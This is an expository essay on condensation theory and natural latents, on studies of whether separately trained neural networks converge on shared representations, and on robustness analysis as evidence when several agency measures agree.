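The fetched latents determine X_B, so they contain at least as much information as X_B. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) relates this bound to data compression, where joint entropy is the lower limit on average code length.

Ordinary compression minimises the length of the description needed to reproduce all the data. Condensation requires a low score on every subset of the observations, which favours a different way of organising them. The table gives the scores in bits for the three words.

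| How the information is filed | Any one word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each whole word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic under {2, 3}, whole first word under {1} | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic under {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lower bound | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The single latent in the first row is perfectly compressed, but answering a question about one word takes twice as much information as it should. Storing the words separately fixes this for single-word questions but counts the topic again for each extra word in a question. Only the fourth arrangement reaches the lower bound for every question. The concept of a topic is needed only because some questions involve several words at once; if every question concerned one word, storing the words separately would be optimal.

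*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* (2026) splits the gap between the score and its lower bound into two parts. The first is any dependence between the fetched latents that the latents above them don't explain. This accounts for the extra bit when Alice files the words separately and asks about two of them. The second is any uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains after seeing the answer. With everything in one latent, seeing one word leaves 2 bits of that latent unknown, and the gap is 2 bits.

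### Thirty-six points in four clusters

The same comparison works for a richer data set of 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of nine, and the clusters form two groups based on closeness. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

Suppose the shape takes 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), each group centre 4 bits, each cluster centre 3 bits once its group is known, and each point's position within its cluster 5 bits. Suppose also that any point reveals its cluster centre, its group centre and the common shape. One point then carries 1.6 + 4 + 3 + 5 = 13.6 bits, and all 36 together carry 1.6 + 8 + 12 + 180 = 201.6 bits.

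An autoregressive model generates the points in order, each based on all the earlier ones. Its latent for a point contains whatever is new in that point, so reconstructing the last point takes all 36 latents. A second type of model generates the whole picture from a single random vector, as many image-generating neural networks do. A hierarchical model has a latent for the shape, one for each group centre, one for each cluster centre and one for each point.

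| Question | Lower bound | Autoregressive | Single vector | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 13.6 | 13.6 | 201.6 | 13.6 |
| Last point | 13.6 | 201.6 | 201.6 | 13.6 |
| First two points (same cluster) | 18.6 | 18.6 | 201.6 | 18.6 |
| First and last points (different groups) | 25.6 | 201.6 | 201.6 | 25.6 |
| All 36 points | 201.6 | 201.6 | 201.6 | 201.6 |

All three models can make the same predictions, and the last row can't distinguish them. The other rows do, because only the hierarchical model associates each piece of information with exactly the points it concerns.

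In real clusters, however, one point locates the centre only roughly and gives little information about the shape. The hierarchical model's score then exceeds the lower bound by the remaining uncertainty about these latents.

### When a perfect condensation exists

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its conditioned score equals the lower bound for every set of observations. He proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold. First, each observation alone determines every latent that contributes to it. Second, the latents form a network in which arrows run from larger sets to the smaller sets they contain, and these arrows account for all the dependence between latents.

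Some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately. Demski traces this to negative interaction information, where two variables share more information once a third is known. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has two switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and is on when they are in different positions. No two of the three observations share any information, but any two determine the third.

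Because no two observations share any information, a perfect condensation couldn't contain any shared latents. But if the three observations are filed separately, a question about all of them takes 3 bits to answer, and the lower bound is 2. Alice could instead file each switch's position under both that switch and the lamp. Every question then takes the fewest possible bits except a question about the lamp alone, which needs 2 bits instead of 1. Bob could do equally well by treating the lamp and one switch as basic and the other switch as derived.

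A perfect condensation is the best one for every question, so the modeler doesn't have to choose how often each question is asked. In the lamp example, that choice affects which arrangement is better. Alice's is better if questions about the lamp alone are rare, and Bob's is better if questions about his derived switch are even rarer than those.

### What two perfect condensations share

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observations. Eisenstat's paper proves that, for any set A, Alice's latents filed under A and its supersets together determine Bob's latents filed under those same sets, and vice versa.

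Individual latents need not match. Suppose that Alice and Bob both file the topic under {1, 2, 3}. For the first word, Alice records whether it is in {cat, hammer} or {dog, saw}, while Bob records whether it is in {cat, saw} or {dog, hammer}. Alice's bit gives no information about Bob's unless the topic is known, in which case each bit determines the word and therefore the other bit.

The theorem follows from the argument about mediators and redundant variables. Alice's latents that contribute to both observation 1 and observation 2 can be determined from either observation alone, so they are redundant. Bob's latents for observation 1 and his latents for observation 2 are independent given the latents that contribute to both, so these shared latents are a mediator. A mediator determines any redundant variable, so Bob's shared latents determine Alice's. The proof extends to larger sets by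 adding one observation at a time, and exchanging Alice and Bob proves the other direction.

Agreement between two natural latents follows as a special case. To turn a natural latent into a perfect condensation, an analyst assigns it to the set of all observations and assigns each observation to the set containing only that observation. No set of observations is larger than the full set, so Eisenstat's theorem implies that any two natural latents of the same observations are functions of each other. If the natural latent is only approximate, its mediation and redundancy errors both add to the gap in the score.

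A condensation also provides a weaker kind of natural latent. For any selection of observations, the analyst collects all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. The selected observations are independent given this collection, but recovering the collection may take all but one of the observations. For example, if the selection contains two points from each of two clusters, the analyst can recover only one cluster's centre from a single point, but can recover both centres from any three.

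### When the condensations are only approximate

Real models rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the paper also proves an approximate version, the objectivity theorem. It bounds how uncertain Alice's latent Y_A remains once someone knows a chosen collection of Bob's latents. With two sets of observations, B and C, the bound takes the form

H(Y_A | Z_shared) ≤ H(Y_A | X_B) + H(Y_A | X_C) + I(Z_B ; Z_C | Z_shared)

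Z_B contains all of Bob's latents that contribute to anything in B, Z_C does the same for C, and Z_shared contains the latents in both collections. The first two terms are small if Alice's latent can be recovered from either set of observations. The third is small if Bob's shared latents explain the dependence between the two collections.

For example, suppose Alice files the topic of the three words under {1, 2, 3}, and Bob files it under {2, 3}, with the whole first word under {1}. If B is word 1 and C is word 2, each word reveals the topic, so the first two terms are zero. But Bob has no latent that contributes to both words, and his latents for word 1 share 1 bit with his latents for word 2. The bound is therefore 1 bit, which is all the information in Alice's concept. If B is word 2 and C is word 3, Bob's shared latent is the topic, which is Alice's concept filed under a smaller set,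 so the bound is zero.

Because the analyst can choose these sets, the theorem is useful when information has leaked into neighbouring concepts. The analyst can use more than two sets to narrow down which of Bob's latents contain Alice's concept. But each additional set adds a recovery error and a dependence term, so a precise match is harder to guarantee than a rough one.

### Concepts that need many observations

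The paper's conditions for perfection are unrealistic when a concept becomes clear only after many observations. Eisenstat illustrates this with a collection of dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum from rolling two of the dice, and each die contributes to many sums. One sum gives very little information about either die's bias, but many sums give a good estimate of both.

In research notes from 2026, Eisenstat therefore defines an "almost perfect" condensation by three conditions:

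- **Size:** The number of latents stays below a fixed limit.
- **Reconstruction:** Any selection that includes more than k of the observations to which a latent contributes nearly determines that latent.
- **Markov:** For any two collections of latents that include everything above their members, the latents in both collections explain nearly all the dependence between them.

To match latents one to one, he also requires them to be well separated, which roughly means that any two must be filed under sets that differ by more than k observations. If both condensations are almost perfect and well separated, each of Alice's latents should match one of Bob's. If only Alice's is well separated, each of her latents should match a group of Bob's. Without any separation, a few of Bob's latents should determine each of Alice's, and vice versa.

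Unlike the theorems in the paper, these three results have only an informal description in the notes, without exact statements or proofs. Eisenstat says that theorems like them can be proved. He also calls the dice example artificial and wants more natural ones.

*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* proves part of the connection with the conditioned score. Scores close to the lower bound imply the reconstruction and Markov conditions. The converse requires a stronger reconstruction condition, because almost perfect condensation guarantees nothing for a question that covers only a few of a latent's observations. For example, a die's bias could satisfy Eisenstat's conditions and still give a poor score for a question about one sum.

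### Random walks, trees and magnets

Two very good condensations can contain different individual concepts. For example, a walker takes 1,024 steps, each equally likely to go left or right. Alice uses the walker's position after step 512 as her top latent, because the two halves of the walk are independent given that position. She then cuts each half in two, and so on down to single steps. Bob does the same but makes his first cut at step 500. Any choice of cut points satisfies the Markov condition exactly.

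The position at step 512 has an entropy of about 5.5 bits. Knowing Bob's top latent, the position at step 500, reduces this to about 2.8 bits. If one of Bob's later cuts is at step 516, also knowing the position there reduces it to about 1.8 bits, and cuts closer to step 512 reduce it further. A few of Bob's latents therefore determine each of Alice's fairly well, and vice versa, but no single latent of Bob's matches one of hers. Eisenstat expects this few-to-one relationship to be typical of random walks. He presents it as a test case and asks whether a stronger form of agreement is possible.

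The separation requirement is also a problem for visual scenes. Suppose the observations are the colours at many points in a picture of a tree. One latent might give the tree's position and rough shape, and others the details of its branches. If a branch is a large part of the tree, an observer who hasn't seen that area may not know the tree's overall shape. The tree latent then depends on the same observations as the branch latent. The definition uses the same number k to set both how many observations reveal a latent and how far apart two latents must be, so it works only if the tree is much larger than its branches.

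Some physical systems have no such gap between scales. Near its critical temperature, the Ising model of a magnet has large regions of aligned atoms that contain smaller islands of the opposite alignment, which contain still smaller islands. Physicists describe such systems with renormalisation schemes, which replace groups of atoms with coarser variables. It is an open question what the objectivity theorem implies about two different schemes.

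Eisenstat suggests making the reconstruction condition more flexible. Points crowded together give less information about a region's shape than the same number spread across it, so the condition could depend on how well a sample covers the region instead of how many points it contains. But the analyst would then have to choose what counts as good coverage. He notes that the theory doesn't provide this choice, and that it would be more satisfying if the choice were itself approximately unique.

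### The observations come first

Condensation takes the list of observed variables as given. As Demski explains in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), the two observers must already share these variables before the theory can show that they share more abstract concepts. They need to agree on which questions there are, but not on all the answers.

Kirchner's experiments show how much the list can matter. He extracted features from small language models, assigned each one to the word positions it correlated with, and calculated the conditioned score. For the openings of children's stories, features from a sparse autoencoder scored better than storing each token separately. One feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which links all eight positions. For random twelve-token windows of web text, no method did noticeably better than separate storage. Kirchner warns against concluding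 that ordinary text has no shared concepts. A random window can start anywhere in a sentence, so its third position has no consistent role, and phrases or clauses might be better observations.

He also used the score to compare ways of extracting features. In artificial data with seven known yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, did better than the autoencoder in another test, where the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The autoencoder had split that concept into separate features such as "the word is gym" and "the word is pen", and the four features he kept covered only a few of the 50 words.

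These experiments test the score but not the agreement theorem. To test the theorem, Kirchner proposes training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts under the same sets of words.

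## Do trained neural networks converge on the same representations?

Kirchner's proposed test would compare the features that two autoencoders find. Many more experiments compare separately trained networks directly. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, which is the layer's representation of that input. If two networks represent cats and dogs in similar ways, it could be because cats and dogs are natural categories, or just because both networks learned from the same websites.

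### Two ways to measure similarity

To compare two networks' representations, researchers give both networks the same inputs and check whether they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the tenth number in one network's representation has no counterpart in the other's.

Neighbour overlap, or mutual k-nearest neighbours, uses the k inputs whose representations are closest to that of input i. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are these sets in networks A and B, then

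overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. The analyst subtracts the average representation from each one, then multiplies the matching numbers of inputs i and j and adds up the products. This gives a similarity K(i, j), and

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

where the sums run over all i and j. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

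Suppose three networks each represent a picture by a single number. The table compares them with network A, using k = 1.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Hammer | Neighbour overlap with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 0.86 |

Subtracting the average of 4 gives (−4, −3, 7) for A and (−3, −4, 7) for B. With one number per picture, CKA is the squared correlation, which for A and B is 73²/74² = 0.97. Network B swaps the cat and the dog, which changes the hammer's nearest neighbour but hardly affects the overall layout. Network C has the same nearest neighbours as A but moves the dog almost halfway to the hammer. B is therefore more similar to A by CKA, but C is more similar by neighbour overlap.

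Shuffling the pictures for one network would still give an average of 0.5 on both measures. Larger samples have lower chance levels, but the levels can differ between networks.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. They first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's 10 nearest neighbors two networks had in common. Networks that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had representations more similar to one another.

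Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language models by giving the vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. For each pair of networks, they computed the overlap for every combination of layers and kept the highest. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision networks, but the overlap reached only 0.16. Chance for a single combination of layers is about 0.01. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. Their early attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

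They argue that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, and that larger networks are better at finding the best one. They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption. There, certain networks learn a similarity between events a and b of

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

up to a constant. This is high when the events occur together more often than chance. Pictures and captions are then two sets of labels for the same events, so both give the same similarities. Real captions omit much of what a picture shows, which the proof doesn't allow for. Longer captions did raise the measured overlap.

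### Comparing scores with shuffled captions

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. The CKA score expected by chance rises with the width of a representation relative to the number of inputs. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest-scoring pair is more likely to score high by chance.

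They built a null distribution by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and recomputing the highest score over all layers. With c as the threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

max(0, (score − c) / (1 − c))

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

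*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, the share of links that two networks had in common still generally rose with model size. When the lengths of shared links also had to match, the trend flattened at both the local and the global scale. The paper concludes that networks converge on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

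The spanning tree partly reflects local structure, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle*. In their vision–language pairs, these links made up about 88% of the links that both trees shared. The trees' other links matched more often than chance, but this agreement showed no established trend with model size.

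Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibrating the highest score over all layers. The layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold c, and it may not be the layer where the networks' representations are most similar. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the small model now scores higher. The table shows the rank correlation between language model size and CKA with vision networks in four families.

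| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the layers were instead fixed in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration didn't change the sign of the trend in any family. The CKA trend may therefore have disappeared because of how the layers were chosen, and global convergence remains an open question. Two of the families have only three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance.

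Even neighbour overlap depends on the treatment of unusually large activations, which Huh and colleagues cut off before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the BLOOMZ trend at middle layers changed from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA.

### Agreement on categories and on details

A sample of 1,024 pictures may contain only one other car, so a vision network and a language model will both pick it as a close neighbour of a given car. In a sample of millions, the vision network might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the set of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks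 of the same type still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets.

When k was set to 1% of the sample, the overlap between vision and language networks stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger sample, so at least part of the fall in overlap reflects a change of scale. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why overlap fell so much less between networks of the same type on the same samples. In Shi and colleagues' data, making the sample 64 times larger cut the typical vision–language overlap from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between Pythia models trained from different random starting points hardly changed.

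Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. Among 55 models, those that beat the strongest original model on reasoning and knowledge tests aligned less well with vision models than the trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction. More detailed captions improved alignment only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions can't fully explain the gap.

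### What could cause the agreement

Shuffling which caption goes with which image measures how much agreement between networks to expect by chance, a level that rises with network size. The agreement between vision and language networks exceeds that level, so some of it is real. The real part could come from structure in the world, shared training data or shared architecture.

Testing networks with random weights shows how much similarity arises from architecture without learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. A high value is not evidence of learning if random networks reach it too, as with the interpretability scores of Heap and colleagues. Trained models were also much more similar in their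 earlier layers (0.875) than in their later ones (0.274), which Usama and Chang attribute to shared ways of processing the input.

Architecture may affect CKA but not neighbour overlap. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three language models with similar designs had higher CKA with each other than with a model of a different design, but neighbour overlap didn't distinguish the similar models from the different one. The models' training objectives differed along with their designs, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

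In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common from 0 to 100%. CKA rose with the overlap for nearly all the image and text models. To separate the effect of a shared task from that of shared data, they also trained pairs of networks on identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but with different labels. CKA was higher when the labelling tasks had more in common, for example when both networks had to identify the shape.

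Neither experiment separates the effect of shared data from the effect of structure in the world. Even when two networks had no training examples in common, their examples came from the same collection, with the same selection of subjects and the same style. Comparing vision networks with language models separates the two effects better, because a vision network can be trained on pictures alone and a language model on text alone. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they often choose the same things. Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories.

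Shared data and architecture don't guarantee agreement either. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder can stretch its internal representation and reverse the stretch in its output layer without changing the reconstruction. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs met a strict standard of agreement on neighbours or CKA at any finite sample size tested. When they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards.

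*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares convergence between networks to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because they face similar pressures, not because every animal must look like that. On this view, networks can converge on the same abstractions, but a change in architecture or training could end the agreement. This fits the evidence better than the claim that networks are converging on reality, since the measured agreement is partial and depends on architecture and training.

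### Similar representations and shared latent variables

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the Platonic hypothesis in terms of latent variables. It assumes that separate processes generate pictures, text and other data from one hidden space. If that is true and networks recover the hidden space, their representations should be similar, but finding similar representations doesn't show that the networks have recovered it.

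A high CKA score doesn't imply a natural latent. Two networks that store an exact copy of every input have a CKA of 1, but a copy of the whole input is redundant only if each part of the input determines all the others. Networks can also share a concept and still have a low score. Suppose two networks each describe a gas with ten uncorrelated numbers of equal variance. One of the numbers is exactly the temperature in both networks, while the other nine record details that are unrelated across the two networks. With enough data, their CKA is only 0.1.

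Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether separately trained networks share natural latents, or of the agreement theorem for condensation.

A first test could use data with a known natural latent. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Researchers could train several networks on long sequences of rolls from dice with different biases, then check how accurately they can predict the bias from each network's activations. For pictures or text, they would also need to choose how to divide each input into parts. They could then measure a candidate concept's redundancy and mediation errors, and check whether a second network's activations determine the concept too.

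## How much evidence agreement among models provides

Agency measures that share an assumption can give the same result whether or not the system has a goal, just as networks trained on the same websites can develop similar representations for that reason alone. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have debated how much evidence such agreement provides under the name of robustness analysis, the search for results shared by models that make different assumptions.

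### The intersection of independent lies

The population biologist Richard Levins started the debate in 1966. Every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so a biologist can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins suggested treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if all the models lead to a similar result, it depends little on the details of any one of them.

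The usual example concerns a pesticide that kills both a pest and the predator that eats it. In the simplest model, the numbers of prey (V) and predators (P) change at the rates

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators attack, and b is the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. The prey population V and the predator population P hold steady when V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the predators decline and the prey increase. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and m rises from 0.4 to 0.5, there will be 20% fewer predators and 25% more prey.

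This model unrealistically assumes that predators can eat without limit, but Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same result in models with other simplifications, including simulations of individual animals. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, point out that modelers may discard a simulation that fails to show the expected result and replace it with a more sophisticated one that does. Agreement among models is weaker evidence if the modelers selected for it. Agreement among agency measures is also weaker evidence if their designers adjust them until they give the expected results for thermostats and stones.

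The philosopher William Wimsatt gave an argument for robustness in 1981. If each of n methods has a probability p of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is pⁿ. For five methods with a 20% error rate, this is about 1 in 3,000. Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume independence on weak evidence.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models can't be independent, because he requires them to share an assumption. The models' agreement may reflect only what they have in common, and so provide no evidence about the world. Orzack and Sober also objected that the procedure seems to confirm a claim without new observations. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied that the procedure identifies a conditional claim, which is that a general pesticide will favour the prey if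 predators and prey affect each other in the assumed way and other things are equal. On his account, support for this claim comes from earlier evidence that such equations can describe real populations.

James Woodward pointed out that agreement alone would be enough if the set of models were certain to include a true one. Suppose several models of housing segregation differ only in how far residents look when they judge a neighbourhood, and all of them predict segregation. If one of the models describes a real city correctly, the prediction holds for that city, but otherwise the agreement doesn't guarantee it. Wendy Parker concluded in 2011 that climate scientists couldn't show that their collections of models met this kind of condition. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova made a similar point about economics and biology, where the models in a group nearly always share some idealisations.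 They consider robustness analysis useful for discovering hypotheses but not for justifying them.

### Five measures with one shared fault

A shared assumption can make agreement among measures much weaker evidence, because the measures may then err together. Suppose that each of five agency measures returns "agent" for 90% of agents and 20% of non-agents. One "agent" result multiplies the odds that a system is an agent by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the measures err independently, five "agent" results multiply the odds by 4.5⁵, or about 1,845, and an analyst who started with even odds would end up 99.95% certain.

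Now add a 30% chance that some shared assumption makes all five measures return "agent" whatever the system is. The factor becomes

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9⁵) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2⁵) = 0.713 / 0.300 ≈ 2.4

The same analyst would now be only 70% certain. Better measures would hardly help, because even five measures that never erred without the fault would give a factor of only 1/0.3, or 3.3. Adding more measures also soon stops helping.

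| Measures, all returning "agent" | Factor if they err independently | Factor with a 30% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 91 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 1.8 |
| 20 | 12 trillion | 1.3 |

The last column falls after three measures because unanimous agreement starts to suggest the fault. If the measures are working properly, all 20 classify a real agent as "agent" only 12% of the time, but the fault produces that result every time. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, reports a related finding by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann that a large jury is sometimes less reliable than one person when common causes can mislead the voters.

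Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, uses a general formula for two pieces of evidence:

joint factor = (S_agent / S_non-agent) × factor 1 × factor 2

S_agent is the probability that both measures return "agent" for an agent, divided by what that probability would be if the measures were independent. S_non-agent is the same ratio for non-agents. With the 30% fault, S_agent is 1.00 and S_non-agent is 1.69, because the fault makes the measures err together on non-agents. The joint factor is (1.00 / 1.69) × 2.11 × 2.11 = 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two measures together provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

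Dethier argues that this formula applies equally to models and experiments. We can learn from a radar gun or a calculation that an object will be falling at about ten metres per second after one second. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Nancy Cartwright had objected that rival models contradict one another, unlike separate instruments. Dethier answers that models with incompatible assumptions can still give accurate results, and that the formula depends on correlations between results, not on whether the assumptions are compatible. I think this is right, but analysts rarely know the two S values, which Dethier accepts are often very hard to judge for complex models.

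### What a passed control adds

Negative controls can lower the 30%. Suppose the analyst runs all five measures on a system that certainly has no goal, and that the fault, if present, has an 80% chance of making them all return "agent" here too. If at least one measure returns "not an agent", the chance of a fault that still affects the main case falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.079

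This ignores the 0.03% chance that five sound measures would all be wrong about the control.

| Controls passed | Remaining chance of a shared fault | Factor for five agreements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.4 |
| One that cannot expose the fault | 30% | 2.4 |
| One with an 80% chance of exposing it | 7.9% | 7.9 |
| Two, each with a separate 80% chance | 1.7% | 35 |
| One that is certain to expose it | 0% | 1,845 |

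The choice of control therefore matters more than the number of measures. If the shared fault is a tendency to treat predictable behaviour as goal-directed, a coin-tossing mouse can't reveal it, but a lectern or a triangle moving in circles could. A second control adds much evidence only if it could reveal the fault in a different way, so a second lectern would add almost nothing.

### Ruling out rival explanations

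Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni tried to defend robustness with a weaker kind of independence, proposing that false assumptions made for mathematical convenience should lead to unrelated errors. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, replies that even this condition is too strong. If we already know that a pesticide favours the prey, but not why, finding that result in one model of predators and prey still makes us more confident that another model with the same core will give it too. The formal proof that Kuorikoski and colleagues rely on also assumes that unreliable instruments give random readings, which is false when a shared fault makes unreliable instruments agree.

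Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, drops the requirement of independence. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown saw it in 1827 in pollen grains suspended in water. He first suspected something peculiar to that plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. Another possible explanation was a sexual drive in pollen, but he then saw the same motion in powdered minerals. These experiments had nearly everything in common, so their errors were far from independent. They were valuable because each one ruled out a rival explanation. Later experiments ruled out others, until the best explanation was Einstein's from 1905, that molecules of the liquid were striking the particles.

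On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support when the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts its result and some rival hypothesis not yet ruled out predicts the opposite. This criterion is useful for choosing agency measures. Suppose the agent-or-device test has classified the triangle that ran straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, and the analyst is considering computing MEG for the same run.

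| Rival explanation for the "agent" verdict | MEG for the same run | A test that could rule out the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The triangle is replaying recorded moves | High | Move the balloon |
| The devices on the list are too limited | High, since MEG uses no devices | Add devices with a longer memory |
| The analyst chose the goal to fit the run | High | Fix the goal, then score a new run |
| Random moves happened to lead to the balloon | High | Observe more runs |

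MEG does not rule out any of these explanations. The analyst would learn more by moving the balloon and running the same measure again than by running a different measure on the same record.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it works for most groups of models. Suppose several epidemic models all predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease. Even if the prediction is true, its truth doesn't explain why the models give that result unless they can reliably detect whether the intervention would work. Harris argues that this claim of reliability is untenable for models with incompatible assumptions about the disease. By contrast, if bathroom scales from several manufacturers all show the same weight, the person's weight explains the readings because it causes them.

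Agreement among agency measures provides less evidence than agreement among scales, but more than agreement among epidemic models. Agency measures score a record of a system's behaviour, so the behaviour affects the score much as a person's weight affects a scale's reading. But a system with a goal and one without can produce the same record, as when a program replays a planner's moves. Agreement among measures of one record can therefore show that the behaviour has a goal-like pattern, but not what produced the pattern.

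### Evidence for the shared assumption

An assumption that models share can be a strength if there is separate evidence for it, although Orzack and Sober treat it as a weakness. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2014) discusses 14 climate models that reproduced twentieth-century warming in 58 simulations. The models share a causal core, in which greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy, but differ in how they represent smaller processes such as cloud formation. Lloyd argues that the models' agreement supports the core when combined with experiments and observations that support both the core and many of the models' other assumptions.

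Lehtinen (2015), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, examines how old evidence can become more relevant to a new claim. Suppose a climate model reproduces past temperatures but melts the Arctic's summer ice too slowly, and it also predicts future warming. Its success supports the prediction and its failure counts against it, because nobody knows which parts of the model produced which result. A second model that also predicts warming but has its own failures doesn't help. But suppose a third model has the same core assumptions about greenhouse gases, gets both the temperatures and the ice right, and still predicts warming. The first model's error about the ice must then have come from a part that the prediction doesn't need, so it no longer counts against the prediction.

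An agency measure can gain support in the same way. For example, a sealed-off balloon on the list of goals led the agent-or-device test to classify a random walk as an agent. An analyst can remove that balloon, check that the test no longer classifies the random walk as an agent, and rescore the straight run. If the test still classifies the straight run as an agent, the earlier error no longer counts against that classification. If the classification also changes, it probably depended on the same bad assumption. This is why Lehtinen concludes that robustness can confirm a result, be irrelevant to it, or disconfirm it, depending on what else the modelers know.

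Such evidence is most needed for the assumption, shared by several agency measures, that an agent pursuing a goal usually takes the best available action but sometimes errs. Analysts could test this assumption on programs they have built to pursue known goals and on animals trained to seek a particular reward.

### An argument against convergence

Hudson rejects the idea that agreement between different methods has special value. He imagines interviewing three people in the sixteenth century who believe that the sun goes round the earth. One trusts the Church, another finds Copernicus unconvincing, and the third has read Ptolemy. They reach the same false conclusion for different reasons. He also describes witnesses who agree about a car's number plate because the driver has fitted a trick plate that displays the wrong characters.

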